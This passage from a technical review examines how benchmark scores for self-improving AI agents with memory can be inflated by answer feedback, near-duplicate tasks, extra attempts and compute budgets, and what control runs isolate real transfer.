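The likely effect is modest in either case. On the shopping site, new functions passed the check on 15.6 percent of turns, and each time the judge had already accepted the original attempt. Replacing that attempt with the verification run could therefore raise the score only where the judge had been wrong. Suppose a quarter of the accepted attempts were actually failures and the verification run turned all of them into passes. The score would then be 3.9 points too high, compared with a lead of 5.3 points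 over AWM on that site. That would matter for the comparison but probably wouldn't explain the whole lead.

In *Better, Faster, Stronger*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) removed this check from ASI in their main comparison because agents in settings such as customer service or high-frequency trading can't undo their actions and start again. On one family of simulated science tasks, restoring the check improved ASI's average performance on 30 held-out episodes, especially early in training. Repeating a task can evidently produce a better memory, and held-out episodes measure that benefit without counting the repeat itself as a success.

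### Correct answers in the memory

*Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest measurements of grader feedback. Its system, ACE, keeps a "playbook" of short entries, each containing a strategy, a domain fact or a common mistake. The same model plays three roles. The Generator attempts a task, the Reflector draws lessons from the attempt, and the Curator turns them into new or amended entries. Each entry has counters for how often it helped or harmed.

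ACE edits individual entries because rewriting an entire memory can destroy it. In one run of Dynamic Cheatsheet, a single update shrank the memory from 18,282 tokens to 122. Accuracy fell from 66.7 to 57.1 percent, below the 63.7 percent of an agent without memory.

In the online tests, ACE updates the playbook after each answer. The Reflector sees the correct answer in only one of the two versions of the test. Both versions give a valid online score, but for different kinds of agent.

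Zhang and colleagues ran both versions on two financial benchmarks with DeepSeek-V3.1. In FiNER, the model labels items in company filings with one of 139 types. In Formula, it applies financial concepts and calculates a number.

| Online test | FiNER | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, no memory | 70.7 | 67.5 |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet with correct answers | 74.2 | 69.5 |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet without them | 68.3 | 62.5 |
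| ACE with correct answers | 76.7 | 76.5 |
| ACE without them | 67.3 | 78.5 |

On FiNER, both systems beat the base model when they saw the correct answers and fell below it when they didn't. A likely reason is that a wrong label produces no error message, so the model has little evidence that it chose the wrong one of 139 fine-grained types. A confident mistake can then enter the memory as a rule and affect later questions. A correct answer shows the model how the dataset distinguishes between types. Zhang and colleagues similarly argue that without reliable feedback, misleading signals can pollute the memory.

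A calculation gives the Reflector more to check, such as whether the formula suits the question, whether the right numbers went into it and whether the arithmetic is correct. That would explain how ACE gained 11 points on Formula without being given the correct answers. It scored slightly lower when it was given them, but the difference is probably due to chance. All the Formula scores are multiples of half a point, which suggests a test of about 200 questions, so the difference would be four answers.

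ACE's offline results show the same pattern. When ACE built its playbook from training questions and was then tested on separate ones, access to the correct answers during training raised its score by 7.2 points on FiNER but only 2.5 on Formula.

Giving Dynamic Cheatsheet the correct answers raised its Formula score by 7 points, which complicates this explanation. Whether correct answers help must depend on the memory system as well as the task. ACE's separate Reflector may find lessons in unlabelled work that Dynamic Cheatsheet misses, but this comparison doesn't show whether the Reflector causes the difference.

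For a user who can't supply correct labels, the better estimate is that ACE makes the model 3.4 points worse at labelling filings. A reader who sees only the 76.7 might conclude that ACE makes it six points better, because that score includes 9.4 points that come from the answer key.

ACE did not need the test answers to score highly. Given correct answers only for the training questions, it reached 78.3 percent on FiNER's test questions and 85.5 percent on Formula's. Both scores are higher than the online averages, which include answers given with a nearly empty playbook. ACE went through the training questions up to five times, which is harmless because none of them counted towards the score.

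### When a deployment supplies outcomes

Grader feedback sometimes resembles the feedback an agent would get in real use. A coding agent can see whether a project's tests pass, and a forecaster eventually learns what happened. On AppWorld, ACE improved without access to correct answers by learning from signals such as whether its code ran. An evaluation without this kind of information would underestimate what an agent could learn in real use.

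The defence works when the feedback in the benchmark resembles what the agent will get in use. The timing may differ, since a harness can give the correct label seconds after each answer, whereas an accountant's correction may arrive at the end of the quarter, after the agent has labelled hundreds more items. Users also correct only the mistakes they notice. The amount of information in the feedback matters too. An agent told only that its FiNER label was wrong still has 138 others to choose from, while one shown the right label has a worked example.

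ACE's 76.7 therefore applies to a deployment in which someone supplies the correct label after every item. That could be realistic during a trial period, but a company that keeps checking every label by hand has little use for the agent. In the long run, it is more likely to check a sample, and ACE's score with this partial feedback may well fall between its two reported scores.

To decide whether to retry, an agent must learn the outcome of one attempt while it can still make another. A developer's agent can run the project's own tests five times before submitting a change, so an evaluation that allows this is fair. The same reasoning doesn't apply when the signal to stop comes from the benchmark's hidden tests. Tan and colleagues withhold the test code and expected answers from the model that revises the skills, but the tests' verdict still determines when to stop. Without that verdict,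 an agent would not know which of its six attempts to submit.

### Tests the agent writes for itself

An agent can revise its skills from its own runs when no outcomes are available, but this can make them worse. *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* (2026) compares the original skills for SkillsBench with versions produced by 30 rounds of rewriting without feedback. GPT-5.6-Luna, given sixteen attempts per task, solved 75.3 percent of the tasks at least once with the original skills and 63.2 percent with the rewritten ones. With the rewritten skills, it no longer solved 14 of the tasks it had solved before, and it solved two new ones.

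In *OPENSKILL*, Yan, Song and colleagues (2026) try to replace the missing outcomes with the agent's own tests. For each task, their system OpenSkill works as follows.

1. It reads the instruction and the task's files, then searches documentation, code repositories and the web for relevant knowledge.
2. It also collects facts that can serve as checks, such as the number of rows in a public dataset or the documented format of a function's output.
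3. The agent drafts skills from this material, and a separate model session turns the facts into a set of automatic tests.
4. The agent attempts the task with its skills, examines any failed tests and revises, for up to three rounds.
5. The harness freezes the skills, and the agent does the task once more for the official score.

The benchmark's hidden tests are used only at the last step, so OpenSkill's preparation is part of the attempt, like Dynamic Cheatsheet's rewriting of its memory before an answer. With Claude Opus 4.6, OpenSkill raised the average SkillsBench score from 25.5 to 43.6 percent. This supports the claim that an agent does better when it can research and rehearse a task first. It doesn't show that the skills would work on other tasks, because OpenSkill builds new ones for each task.

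The method depends on the quality of the tests it writes, and these were rather weak. Yan and colleagues compared them with the hidden tests on 84 cases, and the two agreed 60.7 percent of the time. When the skills passed OpenSkill's own tests, the agent earned some reward on the hidden ones in 56.9 percent of cases, compared with 48.8 percent overall, so a pass was only weak evidence of success. When the skills failed, the agent still earned some reward in 31 percent of cases.

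This happened although OpenSkill's self-written tests seemed to check most of the right things. On 15 tasks, a model judged that they covered 120 of the 135 purposes behind the hidden tests. But two tests can have the same purpose and expect different values. Some of the missed purposes also involved content quality, which is hard to check automatically.

More practice against imperfect tests can also lower performance. On SocialMaze, a set of social reasoning tasks, OpenSkill scored 82.7 percent with up to three rounds of revision, 79.9 with five and 78.0 with ten. The agent without skills scored 81.6, better than OpenSkill with five or ten rounds. Yan and colleagues attribute the decline to overfitting, in which the skills become better at passing the self-written tests but worse at the task. Three rounds is the default setting, and if the team chose it from these results, part of its 1.1-point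 lead over the agent without skills may be luck.

Web search can also cause leakage, since solutions to public benchmarks may be online. OpenSkill filters the benchmark's name and other identifying terms out of its searches, and the team audited this separation. But a filter on search terms can't exclude every page that contains a solution, so the retrieved pages also need checking.

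## Near-duplicate tasks in the test stream

An agent can meet a task whose solution it has nearly stored already, even if each task is scored before the agent learns from it and the grader's verdict stays hidden. On WebArena's map site, for example, an agent that has stored a workflow for finding a museum's zip code can later find a hotel's by changing only the name. Its memory contains nothing from the hotel query, but it does contain the solution to a near-duplicate. The agent has learned something useful, but we can't tell from the online score alone whether it helps with anything except zip codes.

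### How WebArena generates its tasks

Annotators for *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) wrote each request as a template with replaceable parts, then supplied several sets of values. One template asks the agent to create an account on one site identical to the user's account on another. The two sites are Reddit and GitLab in one task, and GitLab and the shop in another. The annotators produced 241 templates and 812 tasks, or about 3.4 tasks per template. *WebChoreArena* (2025), a successor with more tedious tasks, uses the same method with 117 templates.

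Tasks from the same template, or siblings, are often but not always near-duplicates. "Fork metaseq" asks for a copy of one code repository, while its sibling "Fork all repos from Facebook" requires the agent to find and copy many. Zhou and colleagues examined 61 templates on which their early agents had some success. GPT-4 solved every task for only four of them, and on many templates the models solved just one task. These agents started each task afresh, so solving one sibling didn't help them with the next. Zhou and colleagues suggested WebArena as a testbed for agents whose memory reuses successful strategies. Siblings are useful for that purpose, but they are a problem when someone uses the resulting score to support a claim about new kinds of tasks.

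### A model with three tasks per template

A simple hypothetical example illustrates how large the effect could be. Suppose a benchmark has three tasks per template, and an agent solves 20 percent of them without help. Once the agent has stored a success from a template, it solves each remaining task from that template 80 percent of the time. Memory from other templates never helps, and the judge recognizes every success.

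1. On the first task from a template, the memory contains nothing useful, so the expected success rate is 20 percent.
2. On the second, the agent has a stored success with probability 0.2. Its expected success rate is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2, or 32 percent.
3. Before the third, both earlier attempts have failed with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so the agent has a stored success with probability 0.36. Its expected success rate is 0.36 × 0.8 + 0.64 × 0.2, or 41.6 percent.

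The online score is the average of the three, 31.2 percent. The agent beats its no-memory baseline by 11.2 points without seeing a correct answer or attempting any task twice. But with its final memory, the agent has a 20 percent chance of solving a task from a new template, the same as with an empty memory. Shuffling the stream doesn't change these results, because in this model the chance of success on a task depends only on how many of its siblings came earlier.

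The expected success rate for the *k*th task from a template is 0.8 − 0.6 × 0.8^(k−1). The average over a group of *n* tasks, which is the online score, is 0.8 − 3(1 − 0.8^n)/n.

| Tasks per template | Success on the last task (%) | Online score (%) | Success on a new template (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20 |
| 2 | 32.0 | 26.0 | 20 |
| 3 | 41.6 | 31.2 | 20 |
| 5 | 55.4 | 39.7 | 20 |
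| 10 | 71.9 | 53.2 | 20 |
| 100 | 80.0 | 77.0 | 20 |

The effect depends on how group sizes are distributed, as well as on their average. If half the templates have one task and half have five, the average is still three, but the online score rises from 31.2 to 36.4 percent. This is because large groups contribute most of the tasks and give the agent more chances to reuse a success.

The gain also depends on the agent's starting success rate. With three tasks per template and the same 80 percent success rate after a stored success, an agent that starts at 5 percent gains only 3.7 points, because it seldom has a success to store. An agent that starts at 20 percent gains 11.2 points. One that starts at 55 percent gains the same amount, because it stores successes sooner but has less room to improve.

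### Why siblings may not help

The model assumes 80 percent, but real agents can fall far short of that. *One Rollout Is All You Get* includes a stream of 108 WebArena tasks from 27 templates, which the agents go through three times. Each template comes up twelve times on average, and from the second round on, the agents have already attempted the exact tasks. The model would predict a score of 57 percent for an agent that starts at 20 percent. With the small model UI-TARS-7B, AWM scored 22.7 percent, compared with 20.8 percent for the same agent without learning. With another small model, Qwen3-VL-8B, it scored 18.7 percent, compared with 20.1 percent without learning.

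Weak models may write poor workflows or fail to follow good ones. The judge was also unreliable. In WebArena runs of the paper's own learning method, only 66 percent of the attempts the judge accepted were real successes.

AWM did no better with a stronger model. In *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) ran it with GPT-5-mini on all 812 WebArena tasks, three times for each setting. They gave the model that writes the workflows the official pass/fail results, so that judging errors could not corrupt the memory. The agent averaged 54.8 percent without memory, 54.1 with AWM in the benchmark's default order, and 49.1 with AWM in a shuffled order. Both orders included all the siblings, yet AWM did not raise the average in either.

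This may be partly because siblings can spread a bad method as well as a good one. In Ye and colleagues' runs of ReasoningBank, the map site sometimes failed to load a route in time. The agent then fell back on the haversine formula, which gives the shortest distance between two points on a sphere and ignores roads. The estimate was occasionally close enough to pass, so the method went into the memory and the agent used it on other travel questions. The earlier it entered the memory, the more often the agent retrieved it. The model above is too generous because it assumes that a stored success can only help.

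Memory tends to help more on benchmarks whose tasks resemble one another. *MemRL* (2026), which introduces a memory system trained by trial and error during use, compares the system's gains with the average similarity of the tasks in each benchmark. The success rate rose by 17.2 points on ALFWorld's household tasks, the most repetitive set, and by about 10 or 11 points on two sets whose tasks were moderately similar, covering operating-system commands and Python programming. *Evo-Memory* reports a correlation between task similarity and gain of 0.72 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.56 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

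These correlations compare whole benchmarks, which also differ in difficulty and length. They also can't separate the effect of near-duplicates from that of tasks that merely share a site or a set of commands. Separating the two effects requires removing the near-duplicates and rerunning the agent.

### AWM with one task per template

Wang and colleagues noted that WebArena tasks from one template can have highly overlapping solutions, so a workflow AWM learns from one success should make the others easier. To check whether AWM also helped across templates, they grouped the tasks by template, picked one at random from each group, and ran AWM on this subset. It had 197 tasks, so their groups don't quite match the published count of 241 templates.

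The fairest comparison is with a version of the BrowserGym agent that reads the same page input as AWM, a condensed text outline of each page. (AWM is usually compared with the version that scored 23.5 percent, which also read the page's HTML.) On all tasks, this baseline scored 15.0 percent and AWM 35.5, a gain of 20.5 points. On the subset, the scores were 20.5 and 33.2, a gain of 12.7. The gain is about eight points smaller on the subset, but siblings may not explain the difference, because the results for individual sites are much less consistent.

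| Site | AWM's gain on all tasks (points) | Gain with one task per template (points) | Tasks in the subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop | 13.6 | 14.1 | 51 |
| Shop administration | 14.3 | 11.5 | 45 |
| Discussion forum (Reddit) | 30.7 | 29.1 | 24 |
| Code hosting (GitLab) | 12.8 | 4.5 | 45 |
| Map | 17.8 | 10.8 | 32 |
| Published total | 20.5 | 12.7 | 197 |

Without siblings, the gain hardly changed on the Reddit-style forum, where AWM helped most, and was slightly larger on the shop. Most of the drop came from GitLab and the map. The remaining 4.5-point gain on GitLab is a difference of only two tasks out of the 45 in the subset.

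The published total for the baseline, 15.0 percent, also looks too low. The baseline's site scores average 18.7 percent when weighted by the number of tasks that Ye and colleagues list for each site. Its total would be above 17 even if it had failed all 48 tasks that span several sites. AWM's site scores, weighted the same way, average 35.2, close to the published 35.5. By this calculation, AWM's gain over the baseline on all tasks was about 16.5 points, and removing siblings reduced it by about four points rather than eight.

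Even the smaller drop may have other causes. The two gains were measured on different sets of tasks. The baseline has no memory, so siblings can't affect it, yet its score rose on the subset. The random draw must therefore have changed the difficulty somewhat. The subset is also a shorter stream. On the map site, AWM took about 40 queries to reach its best level, but the subset has only 32 map tasks, so the entire run fell within what had been the learning phase. Chance may also contribute, because with 197 tasks the standard error of the gain is roughly four points if the two agents' results are independent.

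The SteP agent uses 14 fixed workflows written by human experts, so it can't learn from an earlier sibling during the test. It scored 33.0 percent on all tasks and 32.1 percent on the subset, while AWM fell from 35.5 to 33.2 percent. If the change in SteP's score reflects the change in difficulty, siblings and the longer stream together added only one or two points to AWM's score. That difference is well within the noise, but it doesn't support the idea that AWM's result came mostly from reuse within templates.

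Under the model, AWM would have gained nothing with one task per template, so the 12.7-point gain is evidence that it helps across templates. However, the agent was still learning online during the subset run, so the result applies to an agent working through varied requests on one site. It doesn't show how well the finished memory would work on new templates or sites.

Tasks from different templates can also have nearly the same solution. A request for a place's zip code and one for its full address could come from separate templates, yet the agent might find both on the same page. Picking one task per template removes only the near-duplicates that the benchmark assigns to the same template.

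Setting tasks aside for testing doesn't necessarily separate siblings, which are tasks built from the same template. *Multi-Agent Transactive Memory* (2026) samples 88 of WebArena's tasks for testing and fills the memory from the other 724. *PlugMem* (2026) deliberately learns from one task per template and tests on its siblings.

### Two explanations for ACE's gain on AppWorld

AppWorld, the benchmark of simulated phone and web apps, has a similar structure. Its 750 tasks come from 250 scenarios, with three tasks per scenario, according to *Position* (Lin, Lu and colleagues, 2026). *ProST* (2025) lists 105 training tasks, 60 validation tasks, 168 "test-normal" tasks and 417 harder "test-challenge" tasks. Each number is a multiple of three, as we would expect if no scenario is split between sets. The test-challenge tasks require apps that don't appear in the training tasks.

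Siblings in the test therefore help an agent that learns online but not one that learns only from the training tasks. Whatever the order, two of every three tasks come after at least one sibling. Zhang and colleagues ran ACE both ways with DeepSeek-V3.1. In the runs below, ACE had no access to correct answers.

| Agent | Test-normal (% of tasks) | Test-challenge (% of tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 63.7 | 41.5 |
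| ACE trained offline, then frozen | 75.0 | 54.4 |
| ACE online, starting empty | 67.9 | 61.4 |
| ACE online, starting from an offline playbook | 69.6 | 66.0 |

On test-normal, the frozen playbook beat online learning by 7.1 points. On test-challenge the result reversed, and online learning won by 7.0.

One explanation is that the agent adapted to the new apps. A playbook built from the training tasks has no entries on apps that those tasks never use. An agent learning online can learn how a new app handles logins or long lists of results, then apply that knowledge in every later scenario that involves the app. This transfer would benefit a user with new apps.

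The other explanation is that earlier tasks help the agent with later ones from the same scenario. After the agent finishes one task, ACE may store the sequence of app commands that worked, and the next task from that scenario may need the same sequence with different names or dates. This would raise the online score without making the agent better at new scenarios.

The test-normal results support adaptation as the explanation. Test-normal also has three tasks per scenario, but online learning added only 4.2 points there, compared with 19.9 on test-challenge. When the agent started from an offline playbook and kept learning, it scored 69.6 percent on test-normal, below the 75.0 percent it scored with the playbook frozen, so sibling tasks from the same scenario can't have helped much in that run. But the comparison with test-challenge isn't conclusive, because siblings may help more when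 the app is unfamiliar, and test-challenge left more room for improvement.

AppWorld also reports the share of scenarios in which the agent completes all the tasks. Without memory, the agent did this in 21.6 percent of test-challenge scenarios. If every task had the same 41.5 percent chance of success, independently of the other tasks in its scenario, the figure would be only 7 percent. The agent's successes must therefore be concentrated in scenarios it already handles well, where it has little use for a solution to a related task.

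We can estimate the most that stored successes could have added. Both baseline figures fit a mixture in which the agent always passes the tasks in 20 percent of scenarios and passes 27 percent of the tasks in the rest. If one stored success guaranteed success on every later task from the same scenario, and tasks from other scenarios gave no help, the online score would be about 56 percent, compared with the 61.4 percent that ACE scored. Any other mixture that fits both baseline figures would give a lower online score.

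So successful siblings probably don't explain the whole gain. But ACE also learns from failed attempts, so failed siblings could help too, and with 139 scenarios the figures are uncertain by a few points. Siblings could still account for a good part of the 7-point lead over the frozen playbook.

A direct test would compare two copies of ACE with equal experience of the new apps, only one of which has seen siblings of the scored tasks. A researcher could split 138 of the test-challenge scenarios into two halves and set aside one task from each scenario in the first half for scoring. The first copy would learn from the remaining two tasks in each of those scenarios, and the second from two tasks in each scenario of the other half, so both would see 138 tasks. The researcher would then freeze both playbooks and score them on the same 69 tasks, and could swap the halves to double that number.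 The first copy's lead over the second would measure how much siblings help. To measure adaptation to the new apps, the researcher could compare the second copy's score with that of a playbook built only from training tasks.

Some of what AWM stores in AppWorld could help only with near-duplicates. Lin, Lu and colleagues trained it on 50 training tasks and found that its workflow file contained login details and the identifiers of particular notes. When the agent retrieved these fragments on other tasks, they often misled it. (Lin, Lu and colleagues were comparing AWM with a system of their own, so they had less reason to get the best out of it.)

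### A general program for one kind of puzzle

The Game of 24 is harder to classify than a WebArena template. GPT-4o used a stored Python program to go from 10 to 99 percent with the version of Dynamic Cheatsheet that retrieves past puzzles and rewrites the memory before each answer. Suzgun and colleagues also tested a simpler, cumulative version without retrieval, which scored 93 percent. Its order of steps is closer to AWM's, because the model first answers with the memory it has, then judges its own answer without seeing the correct one and rewrites the memory.

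The stored program is more than a remembered answer. One solution for the numbers 7, 7, 8 and 11 is 8 × (7 + 7 − 11), which is almost useless for any other puzzle, whereas the program searches the possible combinations for any four numbers. When Suzgun and colleagues instead pasted the most similar past puzzles and the model's answers into the prompt, without a curated memory, GPT-4o solved only 6 percent, fewer than with no help. The gain came from finding a general method, which is what we want a learning agent to do.

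But the program also makes the 100 puzzles near-duplicates. For an agent working by hand, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet did, the puzzles are more like separate problems, since each needs its own search. Whether two tasks are near-duplicates can depend on how the agent solves them, so a researcher can't always identify near-duplicates by comparing the tasks' wording.

In the earlier model, this test is one template with 100 tasks. If GPT-4o kept its empty-memory success rate of 19 percent until its first success and then solved every later puzzle, we would expect about four failures. The retrieval version failed once and the cumulative version seven times, and chance could easily produce either result. The scores are consistent with a single discovery followed by almost perfect reuse.

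Suzgun and colleagues' other tests show how far the benefit extends beyond this puzzle. In one, the model fills in the missing operators in 250 equations such as "1 ? 2 ? 3 = 6", which a single program can also solve. The remaining six test sets consist of competition mathematics and science questions, which have no common solution. Compared with an empty memory, the retrieval version of Dynamic Cheatsheet had these effects:

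| Test | GPT-4o (change in points) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (change in points) |
|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | +80.0 | +4.0 |
| Missing operators | +11.2 | +41.4 |
| Average of the six other sets | +3.0 | +8.8 |

Each model's largest gain came on a test that one program can solve. GPT-4o gained less on the missing-operator puzzles, but it had already scored 88 percent on them without memory. Its average gain on the more varied questions was small, and its 10-point gain on one 30-question competition amounts to three more correct answers. Claude improved on all six sets, so the benefit isn't confined to puzzles that share a program. Suzgun and colleagues concluded that the method works best when test examples share a structure.

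Testing the agent on variants of the puzzle, such as five numbers instead of four or a target other than 24, would show how general its stored program is. A program that takes the numbers and the target as inputs would need little or no change, while one written only for four numbers and a target of 24 would need editing. Measuring how often an agent discovers a method would require a stream with many kinds of puzzle, each counted as one case however many examples it has.

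## Control runs that isolate the effect of memory

An agent that learns during a test differs from its no-memory baseline in several ways. It reads a longer prompt and uses more computation. It may also get extra attempts or find files left over from earlier tasks. Any of these differences, or luck, could raise its score even if nothing it stored was useful. To find the cause, researchers repeat the run with one of the differences removed and see whether the gain remains.

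The most basic control is to remove the memory. On their simulated markets, Lin and colleagues ran a baseline agent through the same episodes without letting it store anything, and they also retested each trained agent with its stored skills switched off. If the skills caused an improvement, it should appear in both comparisons. It did for SkillBoost, the best method, whose score fell by 1.24 points on the benchmark's scale when its skills were switched off. Another method, SkillOpt, beat the baseline by 0.76 on the nearer held-out episodes, but its held-out results were no worse with the skills switched off. Its lead over the baseline is therefore weak evidence that the skills helped.

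Switching off an agent's whole memory can show that the memory helps, but not whether the benefit comes from relevant experience, general advice or a stored answer.

### Notes from unrelated tasks

Researchers can test whether the relevance of memory matters by giving the agent the same amount of memory from unrelated tasks. Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026) did this in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, using agents that carry out small machine learning projects. In each task, the agent has 30 minutes to build a predictive model, which the harness scores on hidden data. The team then converts the results to a scale with a maximum of 100.

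The memory experiment used a stream of five energy-forecasting tasks. Each task began in a fresh session, so information could pass between tasks only through "insight cards", notes in which the agent recorded its findings, the evidence for them and when they apply. The agent received either the cards from earlier tasks in the stream (matched), the same number of cards from unrelated streams (shuffled), or none. The model, the tasks and the time limit stayed the same. The table shows the average change in final score over the last four tasks, because the first had no earlier tasks to learn from.

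| Model | Matched cards, compared with none | Shuffled cards, compared with none |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | +14.7 | +14.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | +5.0 | +4.8 |
| Opus 5 | +0.2 | −0.8 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | +0.3 | +3.5 |

(The last two shuffled figures follow by subtraction from the paper's other comparisons.)

Unrelated cards raised Sonnet's score as much as matched cards did, so the experiment gives no reason to credit the gain to what Sonnet learned from the earlier energy tasks. From the matched column alone, we might have concluded that Sonnet had learned a lot about energy forecasting. A clear lead of matched over shuffled cards would be evidence of relevant transfer, but the largest lead was one point, for Opus 5.

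Sonnet's gain could have come from advice that suits any forecast, since some of the shuffled cards came from other forecasting projects, on weekly health data and daily currency data. Reading any set of notes may also make an agent plan more carefully. Each condition ran only once, so the run without cards may have been unlucky. Sonnet's median gain over the four tasks was only 8.3 points, so one or two tasks must have contributed much of the average. Cards without any useful content would help separate the effect of general advice from the effect of having notes at all.

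Relevance did matter early in the task. Matched cards gave three of the four agents a better first model than shuffled cards did, by 2.6 to 5.9 points. On a solar-power task, one agent started with an error of 0.54 with matched cards and 1.41 with shuffled cards. By the end, the errors were 0.41 and 0.48. Relevant cards can also make an agent's final result worse. On another task, Sonnet's matched cards described one kind of model as the best known, and Sonnet kept to it. Its final error was 0.588, compared with 0.543 with shuffled cards and 0.538 with no cards.

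*Beyond Success Rate* (2026) reports the opposite result for a robot that has to make a decision and then carry it out. The robot succeeded in 39.1 percent of 202 trials without memory, 74.3 percent with its full memory and 38.6 percent with shuffled records. With its full memory it always chose correctly and failed only in its movements. The gain clearly came from the content of the records, presumably because the decisions depended on particular facts about earlier events. A forecasting agent, by contrast, can work out most of what it needs from the data in front of it.

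### Removing the entries that hold the answer

Even a relevant entry may just be a stored solution to the scored task. Researchers can test for this by deleting every entry that came from that task or a near-duplicate and running the agent again with the remaining memory. If memory still improves the score, that is evidence of transfer.

Xie, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a test close to this one in *Explore, Execute, Evolve*. Their system, RoboSkill, stores skills made of written guidance and code for controlling a robot. They tested it on LIBERO-10, a set of ten simulated manipulation tasks. In one comparison, the agent had a single skill learned from another random instance of the same task. In a separate comparison, it had a single skill learned from a different task.

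| Success on the first try (%) | GPT-5.6 Sol | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| No skill, then same-task skill | 27.5 → 67.5 | 60.0 → 67.5 |
| No skill, then other-task skill | 30.0 → 44.0 | 60.0 → 56.0 |

Sol gained 40 points from a same-task skill and 14 from an other-task skill, so about a third of the benefit remained when the agent had no experience of the task. Opus's success rate did not improve. Judging by the percentages in the second row, each figure probably comes from 50 runs. If so, Sol's 14-point gain amounts to seven runs and Opus's loss to two, and neither is far outside what chance could produce.

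With skills from other tasks, Sol's average time per task fell from 86 to 66 minutes, and Opus's fell from 77 to 44. The evidence that experience on one task makes these agents faster on another is stronger than the evidence that it makes them succeed more often.

Xie and colleagues also let the agent choose up to three skills from any of the tasks. Compared with using a single skill from the same task, this raised Opus's score from 67.5 to 80.0 percent and lowered Sol's from 67.5 to 52.5 percent. They note that both the number of skills and their source changed, so this comparison doesn't isolate the value of experience from other tasks.

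Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Is This Memory Useful For?*, tested individual memory entries on LongMemEval-V2, a set of questions about what web agents saw in past sessions. Each entry records one page visit and was written without knowledge of any later question. The researchers paired each of 60 entries with questions whose answers it contains, and with control questions of the same type whose answers it doesn't. A model answered each question with the entry in its prompt and again without it. Both prompts also contained the same four filler entries.

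On average, the entries raised accuracy by 33 percentage points more on the questions they answered than on the control questions, with a 95 percent interval from 21 to 46. The study needs control questions because adding almost any text changes some answers. When Yang and colleagues paired entries with random questions, the added text corrected 11.8 percent of the wrong answers and made 14.5 percent of the right answers wrong. Subtracting the control result removes this effect if it is about equally strong for both kinds of question. They did not run a control with a placebo entry of matching length, which would have tested that assumption.

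Choosing entries because they contain the correct answer risks circularity, so the team also had a model choose entries after seeing the question but not the answer. Accuracy rose from 15.6 to 50.0 percent on 32 pairs chosen this way and fell from 14.3 to 11.9 percent on 42 control pairs.

These results show that a memory of facts helps mostly when it contains the fact needed, which is its purpose. They also suggest how much a benchmark score could depend on entries that contain the answers, since the same memories helped little on similar questions whose answers they didn't contain. The result may not extend to agents that take actions, because the model answered each question in a single call. On two coding benchmarks, SciCode and SWE-bench Verified, the entries had no measurable effect even when the model read them in full.

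### Tasks where the agent retrieved nothing

Some controls need no new runs. If the harness records each time the agent retrieves a stored skill, researchers can compare the gain on tasks where it retrieved one with the gain on the rest, where stored skills can't have helped.

*Reflect, Revise, Reuse* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports this split for EvoSkill-GUI, a system for agents that operate phone and desktop apps. The agent looks for a stored skill that suits the task and writes a new one if it finds none. After a failed attempt, the same model diagnoses the error and revises the skill, with up to three attempts per task. The team built a skill library from 87 tasks in MobileWorld, a phone benchmark, and tested it on 30 held-out tasks. The baseline agent had no skills but also got three attempts at each task.

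| Held-out tasks | Number | Solved without skills | Solved with EvoSkill-GUI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent retrieved a stored skill | 16 | 7 | 12 |
| Agent retrieved nothing | 14 | 5 | 10 |
| All | 30 | 12 | 22 |

The total nearly doubled, but five of the ten extra successes came on tasks where the agent used nothing from the library. Those five must have come from writing a plan for the task and revising it after a failure, or from luck. The agent could revise its skills on the other 16 tasks too, so the library may not account for all the extra successes there either.

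Chen and colleagues argue that the five extra successes with retrieved skills show a measurable benefit from transfer. But success rose by 31 percentage points on tasks that used retrieval and by 36 on tasks that didn't. If the library had added much to the effect of planning and revising, we would expect a larger gain on the tasks that used it. The comparison isn't decisive, because the two groups are small and the agent doesn't retrieve at random. Tasks that resemble earlier ones, for example, may leave less room for improvement. A cleaner test would rerun the 16 tasks that used retrieval with it switched off, so that the agent had to write a new skill for each.

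### The same budget without a memory

A learning agent often uses more computation than its baseline. On all of MobileWorld, EvoSkill-GUI raised the success rate of Qwen3.6-Plus from 53.3 to 69.5 percent, a gain of 16.2 points, but the baseline had only one attempt per task. With three attempts, the baseline passed 62.8 percent of the tasks at least once, so extra attempts alone could account for 9.5 points of the gain. The remaining 6.7 points are better evidence that the skills helped, since the three-attempt baseline used slightly more tokens than EvoSkill-GUI.

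*Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (Hajimiri, Aminbeidokhti et al., 2026) applied this kind of control to AWM, ASI and ReasoningBank. A web agent with one of these memories spends tokens on judging attempts, writing new entries and reading old ones at every step. The study tested whether a plain agent could do better by spending a similar number of tokens on more actions. The memory agents had up to 10 steps per task, and the plain agent had 15. A simple program also shortened each page for the plain agent by removing duplicate text.

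The test covered 655 WebArena tasks on four sites, with three runs for each combination of agent and model. The table gives the percentage of tasks passed, with thousands of tokens per task in brackets.

| Agent | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.4-mini | Qwen 3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, 15 steps | 44.8 (73.6) | 32.7 (90.2) | 42.1 (95.5) |
| AWM | 39.3 (99.3) | 27.0 (88.5) | 38.0 (115.0) |
| ASI | 41.0 (107.3) | 29.0 (99.8) | 40.2 (125.8) |
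| ReasoningBank | 39.3 (82.6) | 24.6 (81.0) | 37.0 (101.9) |

The plain agent had the highest average success rate with every model. It also used the fewest tokens with two of the models, though with GPT-5.4-mini it used more than AWM and ReasoningBank. Budgets in this study are only roughly equal, because nobody can know in advance how many tokens a web task will take.

The shortened pages don't explain the plain agent's lead. Hajimiri and colleagues tested the two changes separately with Gemini 3 Flash. Weighting their site results by the number of tasks gives these averages:

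| Plain agent | Full page text (%) | Shortened page text (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 41.4 | 42.6 |
| 15 steps | 45.4 | 44.8 |

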